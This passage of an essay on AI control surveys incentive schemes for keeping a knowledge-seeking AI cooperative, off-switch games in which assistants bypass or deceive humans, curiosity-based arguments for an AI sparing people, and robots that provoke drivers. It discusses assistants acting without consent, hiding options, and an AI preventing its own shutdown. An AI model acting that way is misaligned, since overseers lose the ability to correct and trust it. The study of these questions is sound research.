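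*Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) studies an expert who gains nothing from the novice's work and only loses by teaching. A third party, such as an employer or a government, is willing to pay for the novice's training. An AI company that hires specialists to teach a system their own jobs is in much the same position as this third party.

Neither the payer nor the expert can make a binding promise, and the payer finds out how much the novice has learned only after the lesson. Under the best arrangement for the payer, the expert starts with the largest possible lesson and is not paid in advance. Once the payer has seen the result, it fully compensates the expert for the future losses from that lesson, and the expert gives the next one.

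These lessons can never stop completely. If everyone knew which lesson was the last, the payer would have no reason to pay for it afterwards, so the expert would not give it. The lesson before it would then be the last, and the same reasoning would rule out every earlier lesson.

The novice may also never learn everything the expert knows. In one of Kuang and colleagues' illustrations, he has 40% of the expert's knowledge after the first period, 50% after the second and 56% after the third, and he gets ever closer to 80% without reaching it. Patience speeds up this kind of teaching because a patient payer has more reason to keep paying to get future lessons, but it slows down the kind Garicano and Rayo describe.

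Kuang and colleagues see this pattern in the joint venture that General Motors formed with the Chinese carmaker SAIC in 1997. Chinese authorities supported General Motors with cheap land, tax breaks and government purchases. SAIC launched its own car brand in 2006, but six years later General Motors was reportedly still holding back its most valuable technology.

### Whether there is more to come

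A learner will work for future knowledge only if it expects to receive that knowledge. Fudenberg and Rayo show that this expectation requires less trust than a 20-year apprenticeship might suggest. The plan that is best for the expert at the start remains best for her at every later point, so she never wants to change it. The apprentice only has to trust her to teach him each small piece of knowledge once he has done the work for it.

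A controller with a limited stock of files may not be able to offer even that much assurance. If the controller would rather keep its last file secret, the agent has no reason to work for that file, and it can come to doubt that it will receive the earlier ones too, as happens in Kuang and colleagues' model. The controller could avoid this with a system that opens each file automatically when the agent completes a task. The agent would then have to trust only the system, which it might be able to inspect.

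The AI would also need to know that the files contained something worth learning. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it and, as Hörner and Skrzypacz point out in *Selling Information* (2016), has no reason to pay after seeing it. They propose that the seller give some of the information away as proof and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs". The seller still captures only part of the information's value, but in a 2010 draft they show that a mediator can help the seller capture all of it.

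A controller could benefit from giving the agent a free sample. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that a 1,000-bit archive is only noise. It then expects to gain 500 bits from the archive, so at 5 bits per period it will obey for 100 periods. If a free sample of 100 bits convinces it that the archive is real, it will obey for 180 periods to get the remaining 900 bits.

A very capable AI would be harder to fool with an empty archive, because it could use other evidence to estimate what the controller probably knew. That would hurt a bluffing controller and help an honest one.

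### A capable AI in the novice's place

The apprentice wants knowledge because he can earn money with it, so every lesson improves what he could get by leaving. A knowledge-seeking agent wants the knowledge itself, so a lesson improves what it could get by leaving only if it helps the agent find things out on its own. A controller should therefore start with rewards that interest the agent but don't help it explore. Old parish registers would be a safer reward than a design for a better telescope. Garicano and Rayo's expert gives away useful knowledge at the start because she profits from a more productive apprentice, but a controller who only wants an AI to avoid causing harm has no such reason to do so.

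The assumption most likely to fail is that the learner has nowhere else to learn. Fudenberg and Rayo state it outright: their apprentice has no other way to obtain knowledge. Suppose instead that a novice who left could teach himself the rest in S years, however much he already knew, and could go on producing at his current level in the meantime. The reasoning behind the 1/e rule then gives:

T = (1 − e^(−rS)) ÷ r

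If the apprentice needed five years to teach himself, the best training at 5% interest would last about 4.4 years instead of 20, and the expert's gain would fall from 7.4 years of full output to 2.1. She would gain even less if her lessons also helped him teach himself faster. An AI that could work out the rest in a week would be worth teaching for less than a week. A 40% chance that the apprentice would steal the rest when he left would also shorten the training, from 20 years to 12.

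Other suppliers weaken the expert's position too, though how much depends on the details. Garicano and Rayo imagine equal numbers of experts and novices, where each expert can train only one novice and nobody changes partners. Several outcomes are stable. In the best one for the novices, the experts teach everything at once for free. In the best one for the experts, at least in a simplified version with no more than two rounds of teaching, novices learn faster than they would from a single expert only if they have some money.

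Neither restriction applies to information supplied to an AI. A supplier can send the same file to any number of AI systems, and a system that dislikes the terms can go to another supplier halfway through. Two suppliers with the same file would have a strong incentive to undercut each other. An AI that had finished learning could also pass on what it knew to the next one, and might ask for nothing in return. A controller therefore keeps its leverage only with information that nobody else holds, and only until the first agent to earn that information shares it.

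Garicano and Rayo's model also assumes that the expert and the novice are equally patient, but an AI and its controller may not be. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) examines how someone who profits from another person's attention should release information to hold it. The information should come out gradually if the person waiting is the less patient of the two, and abruptly if that person is the more patient. An AI that expected to run for centuries might accept a single large release of knowledge at the end, but it would have to trust the controller until then.

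*Engagement Maximization* (2022) gives a different reason for releasing knowledge gradually: the learner can take in only so much at once. That limit would matter less for a system that could read an entire archive overnight.

The controller must also want what the learner has to offer. In *Training in the Age of AI*, a later paper by Garicano and Rayo, AI takes over the menial tasks that human juniors do in exchange for training. Abraham Kim (2026) explains in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* that, by their test, an apprenticeship is sure to remain worthwhile for the firm if a fully trained person using AI produces more than e times (about 2.7 times) what AI produces alone. An AI apprentice could be replaced in the same way if a cheaper system would do the same work without requiring knowledge in return. This matters less to a controller who wants the AI itself to behave safely,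 because no other system can do that on the AI's behalf.

In Garicano and Rayo's model, a novice who leaves the expert just sets up on his own, but a capable AI that stopped cooperating could do far more damage than a rival business. Under the formula for a fearful expert, a controller who expected to lose half a unit for each unit the AI produced would want to spread the teaching over 40 years. But if the AI could teach itself the rest in five years, no schedule could keep it cooperating for longer than that. The more dangerous a trained AI would be, the more slowly its controller would want to teach it, but the better the AI could learn on its own, the less time the controller would have.

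## An assistant that defers because the human knows more

An assistant that shares a human's goal may defer to her simply because she knows something that would improve its next decision. It seeks information only to further that goal, whereas an apprentice puts up with slow lessons because he will profit from the knowledge later.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision by such an assistant. The assistant is considering an action, such as booking a holiday for its user, but does not know whether she would like it. She does know, although she could not write down all her preferences in advance. The assistant can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off; or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. She and the assistant receive the same payoff, which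 is the action's value to her if it happens and zero if it doesn't.

Suppose the holiday would be worth either +10 or −10 to her, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that it is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, she will approve a good holiday and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. That is 4 more than its next best option. In general, with a rational human:

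gain from waiting = the smaller of (chance it is good × average benefit) and (chance it is bad × average harm)

The first amount is what the assistant would miss by switching itself off, and the second is what it would risk by acting at once. The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes surer of the answer:

| Assistant's confidence that the holiday is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
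|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

This gain gives the human her influence over the assistant. If the time lost by waiting were worth 0.5, the assistant would stop consulting her once it was more than 95% sure. BoMAI's mentor similarly loses influence as BoMAI learns.

Human error reduces the leverage further. If she makes the wrong choice one time in ten, the assistant does better to act alone once it is more than 90% sure, because it is then more reliable than she is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. When the assistant's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that:

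gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how strongly her approval depends on the action's value, and c is the chance that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The second term is the assistant's expected loss if a random event, such as lightning, operated the switch instead of a person.

A designer could make the assistant defer more by making it less sure of itself. But in the paper's simulations, an assistant that is less certain than its evidence warrants is also less useful, and the loss is larger when the assistant has more actions to choose from.

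The result also depends on the assumption that the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. For example, if it could learn her view of the holiday from her emails, it could get the full 6 without her.

Later work sets similar conditions for deference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an assistant that learns a person's values from her choices. They prove that it always stays under her supervision if she is rational, but if she is prone to error, it does so only when it tracks its uncertainty about her values instead of relying on a single best estimate. They also note that people forced to choose between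 options they cannot compare may choose differently each time, which makes them look less rational than they are. Developers often train language models on forced choices like these, so an assistant could learn to underestimate human judgement.

### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their first example, an assistant has to delete files from a computer that runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows which version it runs. Another program has written code that works properly on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. The four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0:

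| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs code for 1.0 immediately and waits only when it has code for 2.0, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the human, even though she is rational and shares its goal, because she would refuse code for 1.0 on the computer where it works and approve it on the one where it fails.

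This problem disappears if the assistant's observations are a "garbling", or degraded copy, of the human's. For example, the human might see a sharp photograph while the assistant sees a blurred version with random specks. The specks are noise, so the human can see everything the assistant sees about the world, and see it better. Garber and colleagues prove that such an assistant can always defer without lowering the payoff, even if neither side knows everything that matters.

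To see why, suppose the assistant saw exactly what the human sees. She could then make every decision at least as well as it could, so always waiting would be one of the best plans. Garbling the assistant's observations does not change how well that plan does, because an assistant that always waits does not use what it sees. Garbling also cannot make another plan better than the best one available before. Conversely, an assistant never needs to wait if the human's observations are a garbling of its own.

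This theorem is the clearest formal support for limiting what an agent sees. It requires only that the controller know at least as much as the agent about whatever bears on the decision. But it guarantees only that waiting is among the best plans, so if another plan is equally good, a small disadvantage to waiting could make the assistant stop deferring.

Limiting the assistant's view can also lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues apply a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya to show that giving either side more information can never lower the expected payoff, provided both sides make the best use of it, so taking information away can never raise it. If the assistant in the file example could not tell which code it had, it would always wait, but the pair would earn 1 instead of 1.75. Showing the human the code type would also let the assistant always wait, and would raise the payoff to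 (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.

### Why better information can reduce deference

It might seem that every improvement in the human's knowledge would make the assistant defer more. A second example from Garber and colleagues shows otherwise. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code A works on 1.0 and 2.0, and code B works on 1.1 and 2.0. The six combinations are equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B |
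|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the human sees only the first digit of the version number. Her best rule is to approve on 2.0 and refuse on any 1.x version. The rule suits both kinds of code, because running either one on an unknown 1.x version loses value on average. The assistant therefore always waits, and the pair earn an average of (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1.

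If she sees the full number, she can approve on 1.1 and still refuse on 1.0. This is ideal for code B because it gains 3 and avoids losing 5. For code A, the same rule blocks the +1 and lets through the −2. The assistant knows when it has code A, so it runs that code without asking and waits only with code B. The payoff rises to 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33, but the assistant now defers in only half the cases.

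The table adds two further arrangements, calculated from the same payoffs:

| What the human sees | What the assistant sees | When the assistant waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | Code type | Always | 1.00 |
| Full number | Code type | Only with code B | 1.33 |
| Full number | Nothing | Always | 1.17 |
| Full number and code type | Code type | Always | 1.67 |

So deference can fall as the human learns more, then return once she knows everything the assistant does.

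If the human knows the assistant's plan, she can also infer from its waiting that it has code B. But the fall in deference does not depend on this inference, since Garber and colleagues find the same effect with a human who ignores what the waiting reveals. Giving such a human more information can even lower the payoff, which is an exception to the theorem.

Restricting the assistant can backfire too. In another of the paper's examples, a programmer's code has few, some or many bugs, and an assistant can try to fix them all. This always helps a novice, but it helps an expert only if there are many bugs and otherwise does harm. An assistant that can tell all three levels apart fixes the code at once when there are many bugs and waits otherwise, for an average payoff of 1.83. If it can only distinguish "few" from "more than few", it waits only when there are few, and the payoff falls to 1.67.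 With no information about the bugs, it would always wait, but the payoff would be 1.5. Partly restricting what this assistant can see would therefore reduce both its deference and the payoff.

### An assistant that knows more than the human

All these results depend on the assistant and the human sharing a goal. If the assistant in the holiday example earned 10 whenever the booking went through, whatever the human thought of it, acting would be worth 10 to it and waiting only 6, so its uncertainty about her preferences would give it no reason to wait. Garber and colleagues also assume a single decision, consultation that doesn't reduce the payoff, and a rational human. They note that a payoff formula may leave out some of what people care about, in which case more deference could be worthwhile even if it lowers the score.

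The garbling condition is also hard to meet with a capable assistant. Garber and colleagues expect powerful AI systems to have more sensors than people and to process information faster. One relevant observation that the human lacks is enough to break the guarantee.

In principle, an assistant that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer. A limited channel is less dependable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing the assistant one additional message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

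An assistant may also have a reason to control what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, describe a person choosing from a list of software versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software but cannot tell her, so it helps her by hiding the incompatible ones. They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything from a human who makes the best use of what she sees. In their simulation of a choice between five products, hiding some of them helped more when the assistant had more private information.

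In another of their examples, the assistant disguises one of two similar computers as a different type to find out which type the person prefers. It deceives her to get information it will later use on her behalf. Emmons and colleagues show that these reasons for interference go away if the person and the assistant can communicate freely, but they doubt that real people and assistants will always understand each other.

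Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how an assistant's private knowledge can go unused. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf is about to collapse. Taking an item from it would be worth −840 on average, compared with +430 if the shelf were sound. The human operator cannot see the damage and estimates a 30% chance of a hazard. She therefore values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve it. Asking her would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the outcome, so the robot retrieves the item without asking.

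The failure disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she then knows to stop it whenever it asks. The model may overstate the problem, since the robot can only proceed or ask and cannot cancel the retrieval itself. Still, the robot stays silent because she would not act on the warning, not because their goals conflict.

### Deference without an information advantage

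Some recent designs do not rely on the human knowing more. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the assistant defers because of the rewards it has learned to expect, whether or not it is uncertain about the human's preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a proposal by Thornley for an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. That agent would not need to be uncertain about its goal either.

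*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) responds directly to Garber and colleagues' examples. Nayebi's assistant has five separate objectives, and the one for deferring to the human outweighs any possible gain on the task. The assistant therefore waits regardless of what each side can see, even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. In the first file example, it would wait with both kinds of code. The pair would earn 1 instead of 1.75, but they would earn 2 if the assistant could tell the human which code it had.

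The guarantee depends on training the assistant to measure these objectives accurately. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay safe after someone tampers with it. But a controller who could build such an assistant would not need to hide anything from it to make it defer, and could instead use information to improve its decisions.

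## The claim that a curious AI would keep humans because they are interesting

Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber both hold versions of the view that an AI might spare humans because it found them interesting, even if it had surpassed its teachers and had no built-in reason to defer to anyone. In both versions the AI would keep people in order to study them, and neither man expects people to bargain with it.

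### Musk's version

Musk proposed this idea in July 2023, in a public audio discussion about his new company, xAI. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reports that he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

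He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with a moral code might flip and adopt the opposite values. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that there is little evidence of such flips, and that a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer moon dust to people.

Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that nothing can do so unless it exists and is curious. An AI with that mission would want more intelligence, of more kinds, and would want to see where humanity was heading. Wiping people out would destroy that information and add only slightly to the number of robots, all much alike. He called Mars "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is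 a bunch of rocks.

This version is stronger because it accounts for what the AI would gain by using humans' resources for something else. Musk also called his predictions "only probabilities" and did not promise that the AI would stick to its mission. When Patel objected that people who study the universe do not spread chimpanzees across it, Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had instead set aside protected zones for them.

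### Schmidhuber's version

Schmidhuber's prediction accompanies a theory of curiosity, set out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). The paper describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the record into fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, replaces a long list of observations of falling objects with a short rule and some small corrections. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves each time it gets better at compressing. In this theory, darkness is boring because the agent has no bits left to save, and static is boring because it can never save any.

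Suppose 1,000 measurements of falling stones take up 10,000 bits. The agent then discovers the law, which takes 200 bits to write down, and needs only one bit per measurement to record the remaining errors. The record shrinks to 1,200 bits, so the agent earns a reward of 8,800. Another 1,000 measurements of the same kind would earn it nothing, because it already compresses them as well as it can.

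Life and civilisation would interest a curious AI as long as they contained regularities it had not yet found. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber says that AIs will be "super interested" in people and their origins until they understand them. According to VoiceRank's summary of a podcast interview, he has also argued that this fascination would motivate AI scientists to protect life.

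Under a minor variant, the "Interesting World Hypothesis", people would be free as well as alive. In *AI Futures*, danieltjw argues that an independent AI has to stay curious to stay intelligent, so it will want surroundings rich in information. It would give humans more autonomy because free people make the world more stimulating. The writer describes this account of what such an AI would want as a best guess.

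### Whether the interest would last

Schmidhuber does not expect AIs' fascination with humans to last. He told The Hindu that in the long run, AIs will be much more interested in other AIs and will emigrate to space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he explains that most beings, such as frogs and politicians, are mainly interested in others like themselves because they can cooperate or compete with them. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) adds that humans will not be able to follow the AIs as they spread.

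In his account, curiosity protects people only at first. After that, their safety depends on the AIs being far away and having no conflict with them. He points out that being smarter than frogs and ants has not led people to exterminate them, but concedes that people have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew about. An AI that had lost interest in humans could accidentally wipe them out too, especially since its expansion would have to start from Earth.

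Musk's own ideas raise the same difficulty. He told Patel that if our world is a simulation, interesting outcomes are the most likely, because whoever is running it would switch it off if it were boring. People whose survival depended on an AI's curiosity would likewise be at risk if the AI found them boring.

Humanity's constant change would not be enough to keep an agent like Schmidhuber's interested, even if it meant the agent could never finish understanding people. Some of what people did each year would follow patterns the agent already knew, and some would be chance detail that it could never compress. Only new patterns would hold its interest. As Schmidhuber notes, the agent also drops a subject when learning more about it takes more effort than learning about something else, so people could become boring before the agent fully understood them.

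An AI that valued curiosity only as a means might stop exploring altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in the part on curiosity in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It uses up a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, then turns all the other galaxies into the best kind it found. This AI would have reason to study humans only while they might still help it improve the recipe.

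### Study without welfare

An AI with a lasting interest in people might not treat them kindly. Alexander suggests that it might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

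An experimenter who cared only about precision would split people evenly between comfort and misery, as in Alexander's example. If people vary equally in both conditions, a comparison between two groups is most precise when the groups are the same size. With 1,000 people, putting 990 in comfort and 10 in misery would make the margin of error about five times as wide as putting 500 in each.

A defender could reply that some subjects are worth studying only if nobody disturbs them. A biologist who wants to know how wild apes live learns little from caged ones, and an AI that ran human society as an experiment could no longer see how people behave when left alone. The Interesting World Hypothesis depends on something like this being true. But this is a reason to leave only some people alone, and an AI could keep one continent undisturbed while experimenting on the others. An AI that left people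 undisturbed would also do nothing about their wars and diseases.

Being useful has not given farm animals good lives either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of the supplement, that hens are still the best way to make eggs. Farms keep them in very unpleasant conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs, and breeders have produced meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. People who press farms to do better do so because they care about the birds. Similarly, many of the people who protect chimpanzees, Musk's example, care about them for their own sake, whereas curiosity alone has put chimpanzees in laboratories.

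### What else the same resources could reveal

Patel asked Musk why an AI would not prefer whatever it could turn humans into, or a million different varieties of robot. Musk answered that humans are worth more than a few extra copies of the same machine, which assumes that the AI would build copies. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an AI that cared about variety would make its robots different. He thinks Musk should compare humans with every other use of the same resources, not just with rocks.

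Diminishing returns give Musk's argument some support. Suppose humans use one billionth of the available resources, and the AI has put everything else into telescopes. The first telescope taught it a great deal and the latest one almost nothing, so humans wouldn't have to teach it much to be more informative than another telescope. But they would also have to be more informative than any new project that could use their resources. If a project would teach the AI even slightly more, an AI that values only the amount of information it gains will choose that project, however small the gain is relative to its total. Using few resources therefore doesn't protect humans. Musk's argument works only if the AI runs out of new projects that would teach it more than humans do before it runs out of matter.

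Studying other kinds of minds is the most obvious new project for a curious AI. Alexander wonders whether an AI would find sentient lizard-people more interesting than humans, at least after studying humans for a thousand years. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* and argue that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human. This is plausible, since humans are only one of the designs an AI could choose from, and evolution did not select them for being informative. But nobody can check it, because nobody knows what other minds are possible or how hard they would be to make.

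The AI might also keep the information and dispose of the people. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, vaporise them as an inconvenience, and use the scans to run simulations. A scan would immediately give the AI most of what people could have told it. It would not show what they were going to do next, and a faithful simulation of eight billion people might take a lot of computing power. But an AI that wanted only the general principles of intelligent life could make do with crude simulations, like those in the game *SimCity*, which models citizens as little more than a set of traffic preferences. The AI could also run the same simulated century twice with one thing changed, which is impossible with real history.

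An AI's curiosity about people gives them some protection. Extinction is irreversible, so an AI without good scans of people would lose information by allowing it. This protection weakens as scanning improves.

Yudkowsky has an objection specific to Schmidhuber's theory, which he raised with Schmidhuber in person after a talk in 2009. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, also in the supplement, describes devices that produce complicated data from a simple hidden "seed" and then reveal the seed. Suppose a device expands a 100-bit seed into a million bits that look like static, and the agent stores them all. When the device reveals the seed, an agent that knows how the device works can compress the record to about 100 bits, for a reward of nearly a million bits. That is more than 100 times its reward for discovering the law of falling stones. The agent can repeat this with new seeds as often as it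 likes, and no human scientist or artist could provide as much reward.

The trick works because Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for every bit it saves. Orseau's information-seeking agent would gain at most 100 bits from each device, because everything else follows from the seed. So the objection is strong against compression progress but does not rule out every kind of curious AI.

Human culture could go on producing novelty forever and still offer an AI less to learn than its other sources. Culture's lack of an obvious end may be the most appealing reason to think that people would stay interesting, but as with the refilled stock in the worked example, a steady supply is enough only if it keeps up with what the agent could learn elsewhere. The number of people and the speed at which they think limit what they can produce, while an AI could expand its other sources by building more computers.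 It could also make its own culture. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity*, sets out to build an agent that "never stops" generating new and surprising data.

Humans could still interest an AI because they evolved without it. The AI's own inventions might all reflect its way of thinking, whereas humans might surprise it in ways those inventions could not. That would be a reason to keep some independently evolved life. But the AI could also let new kinds of life evolve, in simulations or on other planets, and watch those.

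### Getting the intended curiosity

Alexander doubts that the AI would even be curious about roughly the things that people find interesting. If the most complex thing about humans turned out to be the way their fingerprints form, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats. If food culture turned out to be simple, it might feed everyone on sludge. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly points out that an AI that valued truth might be satisfied with random arithmetic equations. People are more complex than rocks by most measures, but they are less complex than static by some.

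Developers would also have to produce this curiosity by training. In Alexander's example, they reward an AI for everything it does that looks curious. It uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons, and it passes every test. Several different goals would lead to the same behaviour:

| What the AI has learned to want | What it might do once it is powerful |
|---|---|
| To know where every atom in the solar system is | Destroy the solar system, since an empty one holds no unknowns |
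| To learn about things that already exist | Stop people from having children, who would only complicate matters |
| To observe the most complex data | Replace people with random noise |

A more careful definition would rule out some of these goals. The first is a wish to have no unanswered questions. Mowshowitz finds the same flaw in Musk's idea that an AI would want to know where humanity will go, because the question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. An information-seeking agent would have no such motive, for the same reason that it sees no value in an inescapable trap. The third is the entropy-seeker's goal. But even if developers know which definition is better, they may not know how to train an AI that fits it.

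Musk's method is to reward the AI for being right. "Reality is the best verifier," he told Patel, because a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists were also rigorous about physics, and that an AI could get the physics right while lying to people about what it had done. Musk agreed that people want more from an AI than accuracy about the physical world, but he still considered that accuracy very important. He also wants tools to trace mistakes and attempted deceptions to their origin inside the model. Such tools might help, but an AI that pursued accurate beliefs only as a means to another goal would also pass tests against reality.

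Yudkowsky and Soares use a beetle experiment to warn against setting a goal without specifying how it may be reached. In the late 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles for slow population growth. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, none of the beetles evolved to eat less. Some became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. This is only an analogy, because selective breeding is not an intelligent agent. But the breeders got the slow growth they had selected for, in ways that a humane planner would have avoided.

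### Survival without a say

Even if a curious AI did keep humanity alive and well, people would have no say over anything else it did. Musk accepts this. He told Patel that he does not think humans will control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that the best they can do is try to give it the right values. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* reports that he puts his faith in truth-seeking instead of guardrails or kill switches. In August 2026 he repeated to staff at Cursor, a coding company he had just bought, that humanity will not be able to control AI. According to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*, he concluded that his own company should build technology to do the controlling automatically before its rivals could.

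Schmidhuber is just as doubtful about control. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because many users will give their AIs goals that conflict with those of humans. He expects the survivors to decide in hindsight which values were good.

The loss of control also makes the plan hard to test. Alexander observes that if an AI follows orders, its owner can order it to be maximally curious and can shout "Stop!" if it starts vivisecting people. An AI whose only goal is curiosity has no reason to obey. It would therefore be better to test Musk's theory on an obedient AI, but then the AI's obedience would be keeping people safe during the test.

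Being interesting also would not give people much leverage, because they could not easily stop the AI from studying them. An AI with enough cameras could watch them without their consent, and if they all refused to cooperate, their refusal would interest it too. danieltjw expects people to rely on persuasion, since they could not control an independent AI. But they could persuade it to leave them free only if freedom really made them more informative.

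An AI might also preserve humans without keeping them alive. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI that cared about its history might keep human brains in amber, or a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged. The most plausible way Yudkowsky and Soares see for humanity to go on living is for distant aliens to buy a copy of the file and run the people in it for their own purposes. Any of these outcomes would save at least some of the information Musk says an AI would not want to lose.

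Musk treats humans being kept around as the best available outcome because he assumes somebody will build a superintelligence. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, disputes this assumption and says people can still call for an international ban on developing one.

An AI that wanted to see how humanity turned out would have reasons to limit people's choices. It couldn't keep watching if people switched it off, so it would try to prevent that. It might also interfere with people, since an observer can often learn faster by interfering than by only watching. Some robots already do this in small ways with the people around them.

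## Robots that provoke people in order to learn about them

A driver who needs to change lanes may edge towards the next lane to see whether the car there makes room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave a simulated self-driving car a reason to do the same. The car has to find out whether the driver near it is attentive or distracted, and it scores its actions like this:

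score = Ent(b before) − Ent(b after) + λ × (score for avoiding collisions)

Here b is the car's belief about the driver, meaning the probabilities it assigns to "attentive" and "distracted". The researchers chose the weight λ (lambda) by experiment. Without the last term, this is the information-seeker's formula, restricted to the question of whether this driver is attentive or distracted.

The car predicts how each type of driver would react to a manoeuvre, using a model in which distracted drivers put less weight on avoiding collisions. Suppose it starts out thinking that the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If it nudges into her lane, it expects an attentive driver to slow down nine times out of ten and a distracted one to slow down one time in ten. The nudge then gives the car 0.53 bits of information on average, the same as one pull of the lever with the red and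 green lamps. Staying in lane gives it no information, because both types would drive on.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the car in three situations. It could nudge into the next lane on a highway, brake in front of the car behind it, or inch forward at an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove the other car in a simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. Each person met both the probing car and a passive one that only avoided collisions and watched.

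Averaged across both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car was more accurate than the passive one for both kinds of driver. The statistical results are very strong for a study of eight people, probably because the researchers took many readings from each person, so the results are weak evidence of how drivers in general would react.

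When the driver seemed distracted, the collision term made the car return to its own lane, brake less hard or back away from the intersection. The information score alone gave the car no reason to be careful around distracted drivers, who were the most likely to hit it.

### What a passive observer can miss

A robot that only watches people can end up confidently wrong about what they want. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a driver who wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is stuck behind a self-driving car going at 20. After 50 seconds, a passive car estimated that she wanted to go at 19.86, because it was blocking her and so never saw her go faster.

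The probing car alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, in which it chose the actions it expected to shift its belief the most. Its estimate was 23.56. The car then used this estimate, slowing down and blocking the driver until she moved to the faster lane, where her speed rose by 20%. In another simulation, the car inferred how large a gap a driver liked to keep, then changed lanes and made room for her to merge.

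Wang and colleagues simulated the driver with a standard traffic formula, which did not model fear or annoyance. Sadigh and colleagues used real people but did not test whether the participants accepted the probing. Sadigh and colleagues warn that people might not react well to it, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive.

### A robot that gets people to show their plans

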